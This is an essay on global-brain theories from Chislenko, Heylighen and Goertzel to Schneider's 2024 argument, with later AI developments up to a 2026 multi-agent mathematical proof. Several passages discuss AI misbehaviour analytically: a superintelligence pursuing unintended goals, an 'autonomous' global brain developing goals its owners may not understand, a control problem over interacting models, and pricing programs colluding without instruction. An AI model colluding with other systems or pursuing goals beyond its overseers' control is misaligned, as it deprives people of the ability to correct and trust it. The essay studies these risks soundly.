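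The insiders grew rich while a planned economy was turning into a market. This is strong evidence that sudden change favours those who already have power, but it also shows that the market wasn't enough to stop them. His remedy therefore depends on safeguards, which he didn't describe.

Chislenko also paid little attention to the possibility of an AI with goals that nobody intended. In his comment for the debate, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal was to make as many park benches as possible, though he thought this would require a serious mistake by its makers. Bostrom also suspected that there might not be several independent agents competing after a Singularity, and without them there would be no free-market Society of Mind. Chislenko's market might restrain one dangerous program if the others were about as capable, but it would be much less useful against a program that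 had become more capable than all the others.

### Fast insects and slow designers

Chislenko expected gradual change mainly because he thought computing power was no use without good design. Suppose researchers can model a small insect's intelligence now, and in forty years have a million times more memory and speed, a doubling about every two years. Without better design methods, he wrote, "all we'll get is a lot of very fast insects". Either slow humans would have to devise those methods, or the methods would have to evolve automatically. He thought evolution would often be too slow, as with control systems for spaceships, or too dangerous, as with software for nuclear power plants.

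Later developments partly count against Chislenko. In 2020 OpenAI made GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2 but with nearly the same design. GPT-3 could pick up many tasks from a few examples in its instructions, which GPT-2 mostly could not, so more computing power and data had produced a new kind of ability. Both models still relied on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers had published in 2017. Computing power did need a human invention, then, but that one invention went much further than Chislenko's example of insects would suggest.

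Vinge's reply to More was more accurate. He suggested watching for a shift from conventional software engineering to less predictable methods that resembled biology, and thought that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms. Fourteen years later, in 2012, a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the present AI boom. Engineers train such networks on examples instead of programming their behaviour line by line.

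Automatic design has improved too. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. It sped up one important calculation in training Google's Gemini models by 23 per cent, which cut total training time by about 1 per cent. This is close to what Chislenko meant by automatic evolution, except that the changes can be informed guesses instead of the random changes a genetic algorithm makes.

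AI systems now also do a growing share of AI research, but even a large share need not speed up the research much overall. If an AI did a quarter of a laboratory's research instantly and the rest took as long as before, the laboratory's research would go only about a third faster. This estimate excludes any help the AI gives with the work that people lead.

Chislenko therefore overlooked a third possibility besides slow humans and automatic evolution, a program that designs as an engineer does but much faster. He was right that design was the bottleneck, but humans no longer do all of it. Other delays remain, because experiments need time and scarce chips, and people still supervise the work. Hanson argued in the 1998 debate that designers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the remaining ones get harder even as the designers get better. It is still unclear whether AI researchers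 will improve faster than their problems get harder.

### Goertzel's objection to the market ideal

In September 2000 Goertzel objected to the central role of the market in Chislenko's vision. He did not believe that all human interaction is, or should be, economic. He saw compassion as acting for the good of others without requiring anything in return, and he thought cultures and societies could not have evolved without it. He remembered Chislenko saying, "tongue only halfway in cheek", that air should have a price and that people who couldn't pay should suffocate. Goertzel later learned that this was a variation on a standard libertarian argument that air is polluted because nobody owns it.

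In the January 1997 post, Chislenko observed that groups of neurons in a brain and members of an ecology exchange no money, yet both systems have ways to encourage useful exchanges. Among people, the return for a favour may just be a memory that somebody was nice and a wish to "do something like this elsewhere sometime too". He expected any superhuman intelligence to be a huge web of parts "doing each other harms and favors" and exchanging information about the results. He saw money as only one, crude way to convey that information.

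This partly answers the claim about how people actually interact. A kindness that is never repaid can still have a place in the system, because it may lead to another kindness somewhere else. Goertzel could reply that this describes what compassion does for a society but not why people feel it. However, Chislenko's model doesn't require people to be calculating.

It is a weaker answer to how people should treat each other. Somebody too ill to contribute may produce no useful signals and return no favours later. In a Hypereconomy, others could still value that person's life and pay for the air, but they would not have to. Goertzel wanted compassion to extend to people with nothing to offer, and Chislenko's model has no rule that protects them.

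His account of the Soviet collapse comes closest to supplying one. Chislenko writes that the new elite took from the population "even the small social guarantees" that people had worked so hard to earn. He evidently regarded this loss as an injustice, and a guarantee is valuable because it holds even when nobody would choose to pay. He never said whether his free-market Society of Mind would have any guarantees.

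## 1996–2026: Heylighen, Goertzel and later theories of the global brain

### Chislenko's ties to Goertzel and Heylighen

Chislenko's closest tie to global-brain theory was his work with Ben Goertzel. In 1999 he was at Intelligenesis, which developed software called Webmind. Goertzel hoped Webmind would spread across thousands of company networks and help the Internet become intelligent. He writes that Chislenko was the only Extropian he knew well personally. Los Alamos National Laboratory once invited them to lecture together, but they declined because Chislenko had no passport and couldn't get clearance to enter the grounds. Goertzel doesn't mention the lecture's subject, but it may well have been the global brain, since a group at Los Alamos was studying how knowledge organises itself in networks of people and computers.

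A link with Francis Heylighen is much harder to show. In 1996 Heylighen and Goertzel founded the Global Brain Group, a small discussion group for people who had published on the subject. Goertzel writes in *Francis Heylighen* that it began with about ten members and later admitted others whom they approved. Chislenko may have been a member, but there is no evidence that he was. Principia Cybernetica Web's *References on the Global Brain / Superorganism*, the background reading list for the Group's discussions, doesn't include him, although Heylighen was still updating it in 2003. Hanson invited both Chislenko and Heylighen to the 1998 debate about the Singularity, which shows only that their circles overlapped. Any similarity between their theories could come from shared reading or from watching the Web grow.

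### How separate systems become one

Heylighen took his main concept, the metasystem transition, from the Russian-born computer scientist Valentin Turchin. He and Turchin had founded Principia Cybernetica with Cliff Joslyn, as a project to develop a philosophy of systems collectively over the Internet. In a metasystem transition, separate systems become parts of a higher-level system that controls them. Single cells, for example, once fed and divided on their own. In an animal, signals from the rest of the body regulate when a cell divides, and a cell that stops responding to them may start a tumour. In *The Principia Cybernetica Project*, Goertzel (2000) describes the transition as the point where a whole becomes so coherent that it begins to control its parts.

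In 2000, Heylighen wrote Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ* to explain the theory to newcomers. He argues that humanity is approaching such a transition because better transport and communication make people more dependent on each other, while their ideas and occupations become more varied. Chislenko also thought that successful systems combine complexity with integration. But his idea of liquidity requires a system's parts to keep moving and recombining, unlike the cells in a body, which mostly stay in place.

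In 1995 Heylighen and the psychologist Donald Campbell had been more cautious, concluding that humanity was not yet a superorganism and that serious obstacles stood in the way. One weakness of the comparison is that nearly all the cells in a body have the same genes, so they rarely gain by competing with each other, while people have their own children, property and ambitions.

### A web that learns from its readers

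Heylighen and his colleague Johan Bollen proposed a way to make the Web work more like a brain. According to Hebb's rule, the connection between two neurons strengthens when they fire in close succession. Similarly, if a reader opens two pages soon after each other, the website strengthens the link between them or adds a new one. Added links that few readers use drop off the page, while the author's own links stay.

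Suppose a medical website's page on migraine links to a page on diet, which links to a page on magnesium. Whenever a reader opens two pages within a short time, the website adds one point to the link between them, and it shows any new link that has ten points or more. Thirty readers go from migraine to diet, and twenty of them continue to magnesium. Those twenty have also opened the migraine and magnesium pages within a short time, so the website adds a direct link between the two, with twenty points, and later readers can skip the diet page.

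A program can then use the points to search by association. It gives the migraine page a value of 1 and divides this among the linked pages in proportion to their points, so diet gets 0.6 and magnesium gets 0.4. Next it divides the diet page's 0.6 in the same way. If half of that page's points belong to the magnesium link, magnesium gets another 0.3, which brings it to 0.7. Magnesium now ranks above diet, although no reader or author compared the two.

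The ranking adds information only about where people go. If an advertisement sent twenty readers to a page selling a useless remedy, the website would strengthen that link in the same way. Goertzel explains that the hope is for bad opinions to cancel each other out while good ones reinforce each other. This works if people make different mistakes, but not if they share a mistake or copy one another. The new links encourage copying because they send later readers down the same path.

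Heylighen considered collaborative filtering, Chislenko's speciality, a simpler version of this method. A film recommender uses a person's general tastes, while the learned links also respond to what the person is reading about at that moment.

A single website can do this alone, but links between websites would need a common standard. Heylighen saw that a huge central database of people's browsing would avoid the problem, but he thought it fitted poorly with a distributed system and would probably be only a short-term solution. The central approach has lasted much longer than he expected. In 2023 a Google executive testified in an American antitrust trial that the company uses records of people's clicks to rank its search results. Heylighen also wanted each person's profile to stay on their own computer, but most large platforms keep profiles on company servers.

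### Heylighen on distributed superintelligence

The clearest statement that superhuman intelligence will be a network is in Heylighen's *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence* (2013), published thirteen years after Chislenko's death. Heylighen writes that this intelligence "will not be centralized in a single AI system" but will extend over all the people and artefacts on the Internet. Chislenko comes closest to this in the 1997 essay, where he remarks that distributed systems "may eventually replace a physical body as primary carriers of intelligence".

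The two predictions differ over whether the human brain will remain. Heylighen expects it to, because evolution tends to build on what already works. He argued in 2000 that a brain plus something else will always be greater than the something else alone. Chess suggests otherwise, since a good player with a computer could for some years beat a computer alone, but a human partner adds little or nothing to today's best programs.

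He also thought the network had an advantage over AI, because AI researchers had great difficulty getting knowledge into their programs, while the Web and its users already had it. Companies later removed much of this difficulty by training single language models on text that people had put on the Web.

In *Francis Heylighen*, the summary of a later talk, Heylighen expects the global system to become, for practical purposes, all-knowing, ever-present, all-powerful and all-good. Continued growth might bring the first three, but the system's benevolence would depend on whose goals it served, not on its size.

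### Goertzel's Web mind

Goertzel gave AI programs a much larger part. In his theory, a community of intelligent programs spreads over computers worldwide, and a mind emerges from their interaction. The programs would find patterns in the Web's text that people had missed, and use them to create new links and pages. People's questions and answers would give the programs more material. In the late 1990s he expected this "global Web mind" within five to twenty years. At first it would be separate from people, but they would later fuse with it through implants, better interfaces or simply constant use.

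No such mind appeared in that time, and his company closed in 2001. Companies did build programs that find patterns in the Web's text, but they built them in data centres from copies of that text. These programs did not emerge from other programs interacting across the Web.

Peter Russell, who had named the global brain, asked the Group whether it would turn out sane or insane, and compared modern society to a cancer. Goertzel answered that sanity was an engineering problem, because programmers could design the parts to work together and repair them when they did not. But he saw that the most profitable Web mind might not be the sanest one. This worry later proved reasonable with social media, where a company can earn more by showing people content that keeps them on the site by making them angry.

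### Where the three theories differ

| | Chislenko | Heylighen | Goertzel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What binds the network together | Trade in knowledge and judgments of value | Links that strengthen with use, and common standards | AI programs that find and exchange patterns |
| Whether it forms one mind | Undecided | One global system, which might become self-aware | Yes, a new mind |
| What becomes of individuals | Their identities may dissolve | They remain separate and varied | They gradually fuse with the Web mind |
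| Who sets the goals | Many independent agents | Humanity as a whole, as buyers do in a market | Partly the system itself, with engineers correcting it |

Heylighen took the most trouble to protect the individual. In *The Global Superorganism*, he acknowledges that a society of "little cells" under a collective system reminds people of Hitler's and Stalin's states. In the FAQ, he rejects the comparison with the Borg, which Chislenko also feared, because a network in which everybody chose alike would be no smarter than one person. This is a good argument for variety, but it doesn't protect any particular person, because a network could keep plenty of variety and still neglect someone whose opinions and skills other people already supplied.

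Heylighen is closer to Chislenko on goals than the table shows. His institute later developed a model that resembles the Hypereconomy without money. In this model, described on PESA Agora, people and devices pass each other "challenges" (problems, questions or opportunities). A link becomes stronger when it benefits someone, whereas in the earlier scheme it became stronger whenever people used it.

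Heylighen also went further than Chislenko by suggesting a safeguard. He admitted that a global brain, like a market, could have bad side effects such as inequality, and proposed an international body, modeled on the World Wide Web Consortium, to correct them. But the Consortium writes technical standards and cannot force companies to follow them.

### Schneider's Global Brain Argument

The philosopher Susan Schneider has revived the idea for the age of language models. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, a paper that came out in January 2026 in a journal volume dated 2024, gives an argument with four premises:

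1. AI becomes "hyperintelligent".
2. At least one hyperintelligent system becomes a global brain, a complex system that adapts as it operates across the Internet and includes or works with the leading apps and search engines.
3. People become "dynamical nodes" of this system, which means that they send it information and respond to what it sends back.
4. If all this happens, those people are part of a global brain.

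She believes the first and third premises are already true. The second is harder to check because governments and companies may have systems that outsiders don't know about, but she expects it to be true within five to ten years.

Schneider uses "hyperintelligent" to mean either a superintelligence, which is better than people at everything, or a "savant", which far exceeds them in some ways and has serious weaknesses in others. She counts the language models of 2024 as savants, since they could write ten pages in seconds but also invented facts. This broad definition makes the first premise easy to accept, but it includes systems that are not more intelligent than a person overall. A reader who takes the word to mean "superhuman" will draw a stronger conclusion than the argument supports.

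The fourth premise is more doubtful, because two things can respond to each other without forming a single brain. A person and a thermostat can respond to each other, but the person is not part of the heating system. Schneider partly avoids this objection by claiming less than the phrase "part of a global brain" suggests. On her account, users are part of the global brain in roughly the way that shoppers are part of an economy. She doubts that using a laptop extends anyone's mind into the network, though a well-integrated brain implant might.

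People can still find it hard to leave. Schneider points out that an employee can't really refuse to use Google's software if the office edits its documents with it. Heylighen had argued that people control the global brain because it would cease to exist if they all stopped using it. They could all stop, but the first to leave would face the consequences alone.

Nobody controls Heylighen's global brain, but Schneider's definition includes a "leashed in" version that one organisation controls. A government could use such a system to watch everyone. She also describes an "autonomous" version, which develops its own goals that its owners may not understand.

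Schneider's "AI megasystem control problem" arises because companies can test and correct their own models, but nobody has authority over what happens when models from many companies interact. It may not be clear where one system ends and another begins, since a single app can serve several networks at once. Her example is an OpenAI simulation of hide-and-seek, in which programs learned to stockpile objects. The example is not very convincing, because stockpiling was a good way to win the game they had been trained to play. A better one is a 2020 study by the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues, in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high in simulated markets, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to collude.

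Schneider writes that the older global-brain theorists tended to be utopian and did not foresee such dangers. Their mood was generally utopian, but Goertzel worried about profit, Heylighen discussed abuse, and Chislenko feared a network with one dominant set of goals.

### Can a network have goals of its own?

Connection and a flow of information don't by themselves make a mind with goals. Banks exchange payments every second, and nobody supposes that the payment system wants anything. David Williams made a similar point as a joke in *Wired* in 1996. His invented scientist agreed that humanity had become a single organism, but considered it a fungus that could only eat and grow. (Heylighen put the piece on the Group's reading list.)

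Heylighen replied in the FAQ that the network's goals are those of the people in it. He defined a feeling as a goal-seeking system's reaction to something that helps or hinders it, so he could say that the global brain feels alarm when millions of people look up a new computer virus. But each person's wish to protect their own computer already explains the searches, so attributing alarm to the network adds nothing to the explanation.

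In the Group's 1999 discussions, Steve Wishnevsky argued that bureaucracies, churches and empires had for thousands of years been conscious on a larger scale than human beings. Goertzel answered that size and permanence were not the most important things, and that a bureaucracy was much less intensely conscious than a person.

Whether or not institutions are conscious, they show that a group can have a goal. A company may keep pursuing profit after all its original employees have left, and look for another way to make money if one fails. This persistence comes from its owners, its accounts and managers who may lose their jobs if profits fall. Employees could be just as well connected without these. The objection therefore defeats the idea that the Internet will develop goals merely by becoming denser. It doesn't rule out goals in a network that somebody has organised around a purpose, or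 whose rules keep rewarding one kind of result. Schneider would call such a network "agential" if it could act without continuous human oversight, whether or not it felt anything.

The economist E. Glen Weyl thinks superintelligence has existed in collective form for thousands of years. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reports that he also believes separating AI from people makes it dangerous and unproductive. Past institutions support his claim about collective superintelligence well, since no individual could run a modern economy. They are weaker evidence for his claim about separating AI from people, because they all depended on people.

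### Open networks and company networks in 2026

In January 2026 people began sending AI agents to Moltbook, a discussion site meant only for agents. The agents wrote about consciousness, religion and their owners, and some observers thought a society of machines was beginning. The security company Wiz then found that about 17,000 people were behind the site's 1.5 million registered agents, and that a human could easily pose as an agent and post. The agents posted a great deal but made no notable discovery. This is only weak evidence against open networks, because Moltbook's founder had not designed it to solve problems. It also had none of the methods for judging value that Chislenko and Heylighen proposed, apart from votes on posts.

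A network run by one company achieved far more. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Live Science (2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. This fits Chislenko's expectation that superhuman results would come from many agents working together. But OpenAI owned the whole system, which made it closer to Schneider's leashed-in version than to her autonomous one. It was not a global brain, since the public had no part in it.

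Evidently, 10,000 agents from one company could try enough different approaches, even though they are likely to think alike, which might seem a weakness under Heylighen's argument about variety. Mathematics also suits this way of working because a computer can check proofs and the agents can discard those that fail. No such test exists for a housing policy or a novel, so a wider range of people and programs may be more useful there. For now, networks are doing well against single systems, but the most successful networks each have a single owner.

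Even the agents in OpenAI's network relied on generations of mathematics that other people had published. An important idea may also have come from mathematicians outside the company. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its method after hearing of unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.
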